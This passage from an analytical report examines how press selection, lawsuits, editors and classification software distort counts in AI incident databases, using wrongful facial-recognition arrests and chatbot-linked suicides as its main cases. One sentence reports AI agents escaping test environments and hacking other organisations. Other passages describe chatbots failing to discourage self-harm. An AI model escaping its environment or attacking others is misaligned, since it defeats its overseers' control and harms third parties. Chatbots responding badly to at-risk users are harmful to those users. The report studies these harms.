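| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images without consent, child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
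| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for hardware | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article could mention several risks. They also leave out some important kinds of failure. GPT-4o matched human coders poorly overall, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the researchers kept only the six categories, out of 12, in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They dropped the category for poor performance, safety failures and disruptions of service, among others. The table therefore doesn't show how often the press reported that an AI system didn't work, as happened at the imaginary bank.

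About a quarter of the articles discussed economic risks, which is surprising if newsrooms neglect slow and diffuse harms. This is probably because newsrooms cover these harms as issues, often through forecasts, while an incident database records specific events. In the AIID's summer batch, only five of the 148 entries fell under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the batch partly reflects what its editor was researching. Ledford's results also fit this explanation. The OECD's monitor had marked 35% of its worker-related cases as future threats, compared with 25% of all its cases. Among worker-related cases in arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%.

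A low share in the table does not prove that the press neglects a harm, either. We could judge whether 1.9% is too little coverage for environmental harm only if we knew how much of AI's total harm is environmental and what unit to measure it in.

The same three researchers used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o agreed well with human coders, scoring 0.90 on a test set of 300 summaries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which formed a single category, appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. Malicious use ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia, and discrimination and toxic content from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel.

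How prominent a risk appears depends heavily on how a study categorises it. Environmental risk came last in the 27-country study, but the six-country study grouped it with unemployment and inequality in one of its most prominent categories. Someone who read only the six-country study might think the press often covered environmental problems such as data centres' water use.

Risks from the way people interact with AI, such as over-reliance and unsafe use, received the least attention, at 9.3% of articles. These harms are often private and develop over months of conversation, so their low share is what we would expect from news values. But the figure only includes coverage up to October 2024.

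In the United States, politics affected both the amount of coverage and its content. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, although the right-leaning group had only about 460 articles. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and an image generator that depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and about police who wrongly arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition error. A database that took most of its cases from either side would include many cases of discrimination, but the kind would differ depending on the side.

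### When attention moves on

Press attention to AI has shifted several times. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the AIID's reports by subject and found that robots and self-driving cars stood out from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, and by 2019 the focus had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. The database also took in fewer reports in 2022, which the paper attributes to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

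Booth's article in Time reports that in 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI, including psychosis linked to ChatGPT, rose. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Some of these increases must reflect more actual harm, because many more people were using chatbots. The fall in discrimination reports is harder to interpret. Discrimination by hiring or lending software is a statistical harm, and newsrooms could easily lose interest in it even if it were just as common.

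The OECD's 2026 paper on trends sorts the reports in its monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that the share of coverage has grown for some themes and declined for others, while a third group attracts attention intermittently. Because the paper measures shares of coverage, a theme can decline merely because coverage of another has grown.

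Suppose the press publishes 1,000 stories about AI incidents in one year, 200 of them about driverless cars. Three years later it publishes 3,000, of which 300 are about driverless cars. The cars' share has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the number of stories about them has risen by half. The number of crashes may have risen even faster. Suppose the 200 early stories covered 10 crashes at 20 stories each, and the 300 later ones covered 60 crashes at five each because driverless-car crashes were no longer a novelty. Then crashes have increased sixfold while their share of coverage has halved.

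These numbers are invented, but something similar may well have happened. Self-driving cars were the most prominent cluster in the AIID's reports up to January 2022, and they remained a clear cluster throughout the years that Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian studied. When generative AI brought in a mass of new reports, the cars' share could have fallen even if the number of crashes had not. To find out whether the cars had become safer, an analyst would need the number of crashes and the miles driven, which can't be worked out from the share of coverage.

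### Distance and language

Newspapers are more likely to cover nearby events, so the locations of reported events partly reflect where reporters are. According to research that Ortiz and colleagues review, the New York Times was 30 times as likely to report an event in New York City as one elsewhere. Another study in their review found a strong link between the number of civil disorders the press reported in a city and whether a news agency had an office there.

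Language adds to the effect of distance. Both of Allaham and colleagues' samples contain only English-language articles, so the figures for Europe or Asia describe the English-language press there, which may focus on different topics from the papers most people in those regions read. Paywalls and missing pages narrowed the samples further, and the researchers could retrieve only 26% of the articles selected for the 27-country study. Coverage still differed by region. African outlets mentioned societal risks more often than outlets in any other region, in 55.6% of articles, and mentioned existential risks the least. Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risks the most, in about 9% of articles.

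In early 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the AIID had missed. The new entries included a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and several Bulgarian advertisements for medical products from 2024. In an Albanian case, a fake video used an emergency doctor and a journalist to sell a "miracle" cream. Such a scam works because people in one country know and trust the face, but an editor in London or New York has little reason to cover the story, because readers there don't know the doctor.

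The OECD's monitor draws on a service that follows news around the world, and its entries for 1 December 2026 include cases from Egypt, South Korea, Bangladesh and Denmark. This wider reach doesn't remove the preference for famous people. Two of the Egyptian entries concern a fake picture of an actress in poor health and a cloned version of a singer's voice, and a South Korean one concerns fake photographs of two actors in a romantic encounter. Another South Korean entry is about 507 people whose parole records had been exposed online for over a year, and even that group included some high-profile figures. One day's entries are a tiny sample, but a database could cover every country and still miss each country's equivalent of the bank's rejected applicants.

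### Harms that reporters uncovered

Journalism also reveals harms that the responsible company or authority would never have announced. Allaham and colleagues cite the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They also cite COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which reporters investigated for racial bias. They argue that journalists can find such harms because, unlike a company's own researchers, journalists are structurally independent of the company and can publish findings that conflict with its interests.

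These cases are an exception to the pattern of news selection. Both involved harm spread across many people. No single defendant could have shown from one score that COMPAS was biased, because that required comparing a large number of cases. When reporters make such comparisons, a press-based database can include statistical harms that routine news coverage leaves out and that a system based on company self-reports might never have included.

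The press's independence has limits, however. Ortiz and colleagues cite a range of studies finding that news was less likely to be published if it threatened profits or challenged powerful interests. Investigations also take time and money, so reporters can carry out only a few. A similar benefits system in a country where no reporter investigated it could do just as much damage without appearing in an incident database.

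## Lawsuits and well-known products

A reporter who suspects that an AI system has hurt people must find a victim who will talk, get hold of documents and satisfy the newsroom's lawyers. A lawsuit makes each of these steps easier. The victim has already decided to go public, the complaint sets out the evidence, and American law generally protects fair and accurate reports of court papers from libel claims. A harm that reaches court is therefore more likely to enter a press-based database than a similar harm that doesn't.

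### What a lawsuit adds

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker had then picked his photo out of a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. In June 2026, Dillon sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) gives his side of the case.

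The complaint connected the arrest to facial recognition and named the sheriff's office that runs the software. It also contained details a reporter could quote, such as the claim that police never told the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect as a "regular". The filing gave newsrooms a reason to run the story that week, almost two years after the arrest. The case was already public, but the filing brought national coverage, including CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) and ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026).

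A lawsuit can also make news several times, at the filing, at each important ruling and at the settlement or verdict. If a database has an independent 30% chance of picking up a case each time, three rounds of coverage raise the total chance to 66%. Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 on a North Dakota warrant, and by April 2026 she was on an ACLU list of wrongful arrests. Her lawsuit put the case back in the news that September, when a trade publication covered it in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026).

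Most people harmed by AI will never sue. They would first have to know that AI was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, which is based on a Washington Post investigation, states that Miami police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches from 2020 to 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that police had used the technology.

They would also need a lawyer, and a loss large enough to justify the lawyer's time. Advocacy groups sometimes provide legal help. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reported that police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after a casino's facial recognition system flagged him, and that the ACLU and the Innocence Project took up his case three years later. These groups have limited staff and good reason to choose cases that could change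 the law or public opinion.

Finally, the law has to recognise the harm. Jailing an innocent person can violate the constitution, and a death can give the family a claim, but someone who has slowly become dependent on a chatbot may have none. The imaginary bank's rejected applicants might have a good claim under anti-discrimination law if the errors fell mainly on one group, but they would first have to find each other.

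### Allegations and findings

A complaint is one side's account of what happened. The AIID accepts such accounts because its editors' guide defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm. Its editors mark them with words like "allegedly" and "reportedly", but those words tend to disappear when an analyst turns the entries into a chart. The public record becomes more reliable only at some stages of a case.

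| Stage | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|
| Filing | One side's claims and the documents attached to them |
| Refusal to dismiss | A ruling that the claims, if true, could amount to a legal wrong |
| Settlement | Often a payment, sometimes a change of policy, and usually no ruling on the facts |
| Verdict or judgment after trial | A finding based on evidence from both sides, though the loser may appeal |

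In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a police detective go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided what he did, but a headline could easily make the ruling sound like a finding that he had made such an arrest.

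Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque. That is good evidence that police arrested the wrong man, which may be all an analyst needs to count wrongful arrests. It is much less certain whether the detective relied on the match alone.

*Whose Risks Count?*, a comparison of AI incidents with companies' securities filings, also cautions that incident databases record allegations as well as established facts. Counting every complaint as a harm will include some claims that later fail, but waiting for verdicts would leave out most cases, including many in which the allegations are true. A count can be treated as a lower bound on harms only if someone has checked the evidence for each case, whatever stage its lawsuit has reached.

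### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after false facial recognition results. Two of the arrests were in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues had earlier used the ACLU's cases to count ten arrests in eight states through 2024. They called this a likely undercount because it included only cases that had reached the courts or the press. The April list includes 11 arrests through 2024.

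The eleventh is Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after military police stopped her in Oklahoma in June 2021 on warrants for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software. The investigator told police in one county that the software had identified her, but told police in the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Even some of the police therefore had no clear sign that an AI system was involved.

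The ACLU sent complaint letters about Kimberlee Williams's arrest to three Maryland police departments on 14 April 2026, almost five years after it happened (ACLU, *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The AI Incident Database now lists the case under 2021, with one report attached. Anyone who counted the 2021 arrests before April 2026 would have found half as many as the list now shows.

More cases have appeared since. In June the ACLU counted 15 known people and mentioned a North Carolina man whose arrest had become public only the week before. The April list omits Osorio's arrest, which also happened in 2024. It also omits Francisco Arteaga, who spent four years in detention after a misidentification in New Jersey in 2019, according to the AIID's entry on the Washington Post investigation. The list is incomplete even for cases that reporters have covered.

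The ACLU's list is still strong evidence that this kind of failure recurs across many police departments, with similar steps each time. In at least seven cases, police put the person the software had picked in a photo line-up, and a witness chose the same person. Because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, the witness's choice was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The ACLU represents several of the people listed and wants tighter limits on the technology, so its descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as any litigant's. But its lawyers actively look for cases, which probably makes the list more complete than one based on news alerts.

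The list cannot show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. Mengesha and colleagues found a figure of about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies up to April 2023, but state and local police do most of the searching, and nobody has an inventory of their searches. A police force's absence from the list is also weak evidence that it made no wrongful arrests. Miami police made none of the 14 arrests on the list, but if one in 100 of the city's 186 arrests had been of the wrong person, there would have been about two such cases, and with so few defendants informed, both could easily have gone unnoticed.

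The list cannot show a trend either, although it has the same number of arrests (two) in 2022 and 2024. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AIID and found six matching entries for each year, but the 2022 entries described six people and the 2024 entries described between 15 and 71, or 2.5 to almost 12 times as many. They declined to say whether the risk had risen or fallen. Recent years will also gain cases as more people find lawyers, so a fall in the latest figures would mean very little.

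Most of the people on the list are Black. Yu and Wessler point to tests in which facial recognition produced more false matches for people of colour, and this probably explains part of the pattern. How police use the software, whom they choose to arrest and which cases lawyers take on could also contribute, but 14 cases are far too few to separate these causes.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

The arrest lawsuits are against police and may barely mention the company that made the software, whereas headlines about chatbot lawsuits name the product. From 2024 to 2026, several widely reported stories described people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot, in many cases over thousands of messages. Families sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and had contributed to the deaths.

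Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for U.S. cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the AIID they found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025, only six of which were about individual people. The other six were safety tests and composite entries, which describe a pattern or warning instead of one event.

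The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite entries, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Four people were harmed in the three 2025 cases. Many of the 77 entries were about a death or the lawsuit that followed it. A lawsuit can stay in the news for years, and the OECD's software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one death can produce a series of entries.

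The cleaned figures also rose, from one case to three in the monitor and from two to six in the AIID. But with numbers this small, one law firm filing several complaints in a week could double the yearly total. The difference between three and six cases for the same country and year is another reason not to conclude much from either figure.

A death can enter this record only if someone connects it with a chatbot. Usually a relative has to unlock the phone, find the conversations and be willing to make them public. Parents of a teenager are well placed to do this, and they make sympathetic claimants. When an adult who lived alone dies, there may be nobody to look for the conversations. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the high-profile cases involve teenagers. Teenagers may well be at greater risk, but these selection effects would make them prominent in the record even if they weren't.

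In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health harms among teenagers, according to a CNN story that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement makes news, but it usually means that no jury hears the evidence on whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. Company documents that would have come out at trial may stay private, and the word "allegedly" can stay in the database entry indefinitely.

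If companies settle the claims they most expect to lose, the cases that reach a verdict will make the products look safer than the full set would. Companies might instead settle weak claims to avoid bad publicity, which would have the opposite effect. Outsiders can rarely tell from the terms of a private settlement which has happened. If a company pays a family for its silence before anyone files a complaint, the case may leave no public trace.

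Settlements can also make useful facts public. When Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, the city agreed to stop officers from seeking arrest warrants based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Readers can learn more about how to prevent such arrests from that agreement than they could have from a payment with no published terms.

### Which companies fill the databases

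*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* named six companies, including Tesla, Facebook and Google, as the AIID's leading deployers. Together they accounted for about a quarter of the database's 657 incidents in May 2024. *Whose Risks Count?* covers 9,001 incidents from three databases up to September 2026. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to American securities filings. Those companies' matched incidents make up about 16% of all 9,001, because most incidents involve no company that makes such filings. The matched set leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X.

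Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer, probably because scammers seldom reveal which tool they used to make a fake video. Each company's share of the incidents therefore depends partly on how easily reporters can identify its product. A reporter can recognise a Tesla by its badge, but a cloned voice on the phone could have come from dozens of programs.

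In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) tried to trace the systems behind 135 AIID incidents from January 2022 to March 2024. They excluded 23 because the entries didn't identify a system or model well enough, and another 12 for other reasons. The remaining 100 incidents involved only 54 different systems, and for 29 of those they couldn't find out which model was behind the product. An entry often records the brand that a journalist saw, and readers may learn little from it about the technology that failed.

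Reporters have good reasons to prefer familiar brands. "ChatGPT" needs no explanation in a headline, and readers who use a product will want to know if it is dangerous. Some people also use the name for any chatbot, so an article about "ChatGPT" may concern a different company's product, and a database editor who relies on the article will repeat the mistake. An entry can also single out one developer when the products are less famous. The AIID's entry on the Washington Post investigation covers many police departments but names only Clearview AI, grouping the other developers as "Facial recognition system developers".

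A well-known product usually also has many users, which alone would give it more incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to about 60% over 2024 and 2025. If all chatbots were equally risky and received equal coverage, OpenAI's products would have accounted for well over half of chatbot incidents in those years. OpenAI's high total would be evidence of extra attention only if its share of comparable incidents were clearly higher than its share of users.

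Character.AI features in the deaths and lawsuits far more than its size would suggest. It had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, while the better-known ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by that December. Character.AI's personas are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them, so the product may be riskier. Lawyers and reporters may also be more likely to take up a case about a child. The number of lawsuits can't show how much each explanation matters.

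A company's share of incidents can exceed its share of use even when the data don't come from press coverage. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues put Waymo's share of those reports at 68% and its share of the industry's miles at around 49%. The two figures cover different periods, and Waymo may drive more in busy cities or report more thoroughly than its rivals. If the 68% had come from newspaper stories, many people would have attributed the whole gap to Waymo's fame.

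Adjusting for how much each product is used wouldn't remove the effect of press attention, even if use could be measured perfectly. To isolate the effect of fame, researchers could find harms through a source that doesn't depend on the press, then check what share of each company's cases became news. Without such a source, a company's share of entries is best treated as a guide to whose failures the public hears about.

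### What drug safety shows about publicity

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients, companies and lawyers, and have long worried that publicity distorts the totals. A rise in reports that follows a warning, news coverage or a lawsuit is called stimulated reporting. The resulting error in comparisons between drugs is called notoriety bias. People become more likely to report a suspected side effect for a drug that is known for it, so that drug looks worse than competing drugs.

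Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013), in *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease*, studied reports to the American drug regulator, the FDA, about isotretinoin, an acne drug that was the subject of many lawsuits. Lawyers had submitted 1,944 of the 2,214 reports linking the drug to bowel disease, or 88%. Across all drugs and reactions, lawyers submitted 3.6% of reports. Without the lawyers' reports, the isotretinoin total would have been 270, about an eighth as many. The people in those reports may have been ill, and the drug may or may not have been the cause. But comparing isotretinoin's total with the total for a drug that nobody was suing over would have been seriously misleading.

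Publicity doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Stimulated reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared changes in reports for 100 drugs around FDA safety alerts with changes around sham alert dates. In the short term, reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. A few drugs did show a jump, but overall, increases were no more common than chance would produce.

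These results are compatible because a doctor who reads an official alert gains nothing by filing a report, while a law firm preparing a case has a strong incentive to find more people with the same complaint. AI incident databases may likewise be more sensitive to a campaign of lawsuits against one chatbot than to a regulator's warning about all chatbots. The size of the effect for a drug can't simply be applied to AI, since a lawyer can report a side effect directly to the FDA, while most AI cases reach a database through news coverage.

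The dates in the databases can partly show why new entries follow a first lawsuit. If the lawsuit prompts people to come forward with older cases, many of the new entries should describe harms that happened before it. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest, for example, happened before the publicity around facial recognition but was entered after it. If the product has become more dangerous, most new entries should describe recent harms. An analyst would have to use the date of the harm instead of the date of the article, and wait several years for cases that are slow to be reported.

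## How editors and classification software change the count

Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a man killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. His family sues in August and the company settles the following January, and the press covers both events. Under the AIID's rules, this coverage should produce one incident with at least three reports attached. The OECD's monitor, AIM, could have three entries, two in one year and one in the next. The difference comes from how each database turns the same articles into entries.

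### How the AIID builds an entry

The AIID depends on people sending in articles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the rest. *From Incidents to Insights*, which used data up to March 2025, found that most submitters had sent a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former AIID editors.

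Most contributors submit articles they come across. Some also set up keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to find foreign-language stories. The number of entries on a subject can therefore rise when an active contributor sets up a new alert, or fall when one loses interest, even if press coverage stays the same.

The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, so its editors do much of the selection. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. An editor has to find a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, actual harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Editors usually test the causal link by asking whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system.

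This test excludes some stories that a keyword search would pick up. If a company collects employee data for an AI project and leaks it through an ordinary security lapse, the leak is out of scope because AI didn't cause it. A chatbot outage is also out of scope, even if many users complain, unless it leads to consequential harm. An invented legal citation counts as an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but not if a colleague catches it in a draft.

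The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set", so its definition of an incident has changed over the years its annual totals cover. By 2022, its review queue had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet caused harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) set out a separate category for these, called issues. The October 2026 rules apply by default to new entries and to old ones that editors are actively revising, so some older entries might not meet them.

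Editors also decide whether a report describes a new incident, which raises the count, or belongs to an existing one. They should attach a later article, lawsuit or regulator's response to the existing incident. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, warn that doing this by hand can produce inconsistent judgements. They tested software that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The software did much better with full texts than with titles alone. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, so the test didn't show whether the software can recognise a new one.

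In March 2025, the AIID had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident, with a range from one to 58. The number of reports is a poor measure of public interest, although McGregor originally treated it as a rough one. An article becomes a report only if someone submits it, and Atherton and McGregor ask editors to add reports that bring new facts, an official document or a different perspective, and to avoid copies of the same story. For the earliest incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, the collectors looked through the first three pages of Google results. That helps explain why the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had only 18 reports in 2020, when the press must have published thousands of articles about them. Counting articles in a news archive would be a better way to measure attention.

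### How AIM builds an entry

AIM's software does most of this work without human editors. The table lists the steps in the OECD's account of its method and gives an example of how each can affect the count.

| Step | What the software does | Possible effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| News feed | A service called Event Registry groups articles into events. AIM takes those with tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition" | A harmful decision that reporters blame on "the computer" may never enter |
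| Event filter | A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary and discards events that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated | The larger model cannot rescue an event that the smaller one has discarded |
| Article vote | The models label each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label | If two of three articles dwell on future risks, an incident can become a hazard |
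| Grouping | The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model decides whether to merge the event with any of them | Two differently worded summaries of one event can become two entries |
| Updating | The software adds new articles to an event for four days | Later articles are likely to become a separate event |

The OECD gives two figures for how many new incidents and hazards this process produces, about 10 a day and an average of 30 a day. The totals on its website support the higher figure. They rose from about 18,935, when the newest entry was from 10 November 2026, to about 19,533, when the newest was from 1 December, an increase of roughly 28 a day.

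The software examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and has to reject nearly all of them, so a small error rate can change the count substantially. If 970 of those events were unrelated to any harm or hazard and the software wrongly accepted 1% of them, it would add about ten false entries a day, a third of a daily total of 30.

The OECD's published account of its method may also be incomplete. It does not describe categories such as "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which appear in the software's explanations for its labels. An outside analyst can't easily tell when the OECD introduced these categories or whether they changed the number of entries.

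The larger change came in November 2024, when the OECD began using the process in the table. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that the earlier system used a model called RoBERTa to classify pairs of names, such as a company and a product, within a single sentence. The new models read summaries and articles, so they could easily accept events that the old one missed and reject others that it accepted. A jump in the totals around that date may therefore not reflect any change in AI harm.

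The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the new method. This should eventually make the series more consistent, but until the work is finished, the older years will mix old and new labels, and the total for 2023 may depend on when an analyst looks it up. Relabelling may also leave a bias. If the OECD re-examines only the entries that the old system collected, it can remove that system's false alarms but can't recover the events it missed, so the counts for the early years would be too low and the later rise would look too steep.

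### When coverage resumes

AIM's grouping step should catch some articles published after the four-day limit, but an article about a lawsuit may not look much like one about the death that led to it.

One AIM entry from 4 December 2026 covers the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The AIID's editors would normally treat such an investigation as a response to the break-ins and attach the article to those incidents.

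Duplicates can appear even without a gap in coverage. On the same day, AIM gained two entries about Bitcoin's fall below $50,000, which both summaries attribute to fears that AI could break the currency's encryption. One summary also mentions quantum computing. The software listed economic harm for one entry and no type of harm for the other, so an analyst who filtered for economic harm would find only one.

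Splitting one incident into several entries can create a false trend as well as inflate the total. Suppose chatbots contribute to ten deaths every year, and each death makes the news when it happens, a year later when the family sues, and a year after that when a judge rules. If every round of coverage becomes a separate entry, the database will gain 10 entries in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, even though the number of deaths per year stays the same.

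### Counting chatbot self-harm cases in two databases

Mengesha and colleagues ran similar but not identical searches of the AIID and AIM for conversations in which chatbots had responded badly to users at risk of self-harm. For the AIID, they used a language model to judge whether each entry matched and to estimate how many harms it described. For AIM, they filtered for American cases that involved chatbots or generated content and led to death, injury or psychological harm. AIM has no bulk download, so they combined the search results from batches of up to 100.

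| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AIID: estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| AIM: distinct individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Cleaning removed 81 of AIM's 85 matching entries, or 95%. In both databases, it cut the increase to threefold.

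The enormous estimate for 2025 comes from the way the researchers added up the entries. The model gave each matching entry a range for the number of harms, and the program summed the ranges. An entry about one person's suicide would normally add one. Three of the 2025 entries were composites, and two of these account for nearly all of the total. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. (The third was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.)

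A chart of these totals would show at least a 5,000-fold rise in a year, whereas the researchers' own estimate of harmful conversations, based on usage data, rose only about 1.7-fold. OpenAI's statement also concerned users at risk, not conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, so some of the people counted in the 2025 figure may not fit the question.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. This is plausible for common harms such as bad chatbot replies, but riskier to assume for rare ones, because a few deaths with many follow-up stories could easily produce more entries than deaths. AIM's 77 entries for 2025 included four identifiable people who had been harmed, so 77 is not a safe minimum for the number of victims.

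Human readers also disagree about which entries match. When four people judged a sample of AIID entries on chatbots, their average agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The language model's average agreement with them was 0.81. The test was too small to show that the model is better than a person, but it suggests that two careful analysts could get different totals from the same database.

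### Studies, trends and warnings

Composite entries are common in AIM partly because the OECD defines an incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, covers a study of the records of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, some of whom seemed to have got worse after using chatbots. The software labelled it an incident because the study "provides evidence of realized harm". That may be a fair reading of the definition, but the entry adds one to the count, as a single car crash would. The OECD also lists a Finnish study that used Reddit posts and interviews to examine Replika, a companion chatbot.

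Under the AIID's current rules, a study that describes a pattern without identifiable events should count as an issue, not an incident. Tests that cause no harm outside the laboratory should not count as incidents either. Yet the 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 included three safety tests as well as the three composites, so the written rules do not guarantee that such entries are excluded.

The 17 newest entries on the OECD's list in early December 2026 suggest how much sorting an analyst would have to do. The software had labelled 11 as hazards and six as incidents. Three of the six incidents described a particular event, such as a Vietnamese fabric seller's use of ChatGPT to copy a designer's work. The others were a report on phishing trends in Hungary, an estimate that Brazil loses up to 57.8 billion reais a year to AI-enabled fraud, and new Chinese rules on insider trading. The Brazilian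 estimate counts as one entry, though it may cover an enormous number of separate frauds.

The hazards included warnings by Bill Gates and by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars, and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to protect encryption from AI. One entry combined a forthcoming Samsung robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese company's military robots. Seventeen entries are too few to estimate an error rate, and many of them fit the OECD's broad definition of a hazard.

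A database can also include an event that turns out not to involve AI. A video that the press calls a deepfake may be genuine, or edited with ordinary software. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to revise or remove an entry when later reporting undermines its central claim. This works only if somebody publishes a correction and an editor sees it, and corrections usually get less attention than the original story.

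### Cases that the editors themselves find ambiguous

For some events, there is no obviously correct number of incidents to record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and described the ones they found most difficult. In the Dutch child benefit scandal, they could not tell exactly when the discriminatory part of the algorithm came into use. It was also unclear when the harm ended, because the accusations led to many children going into foster care. The AIID records the scandal as one incident, though an editor could reasonably have treated the harm to each family as a separate one.

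Repeated failures of the same product are also hard to count. The AIID has entries for individual Tesla crashes, but it also has a single entry for a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot software after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Press and official accounts often lack the details an editor would need to tell such accidents apart. A count of entries can therefore understate the number of crashes, or include a crash twice if it has its own entry and is part of the investigation.

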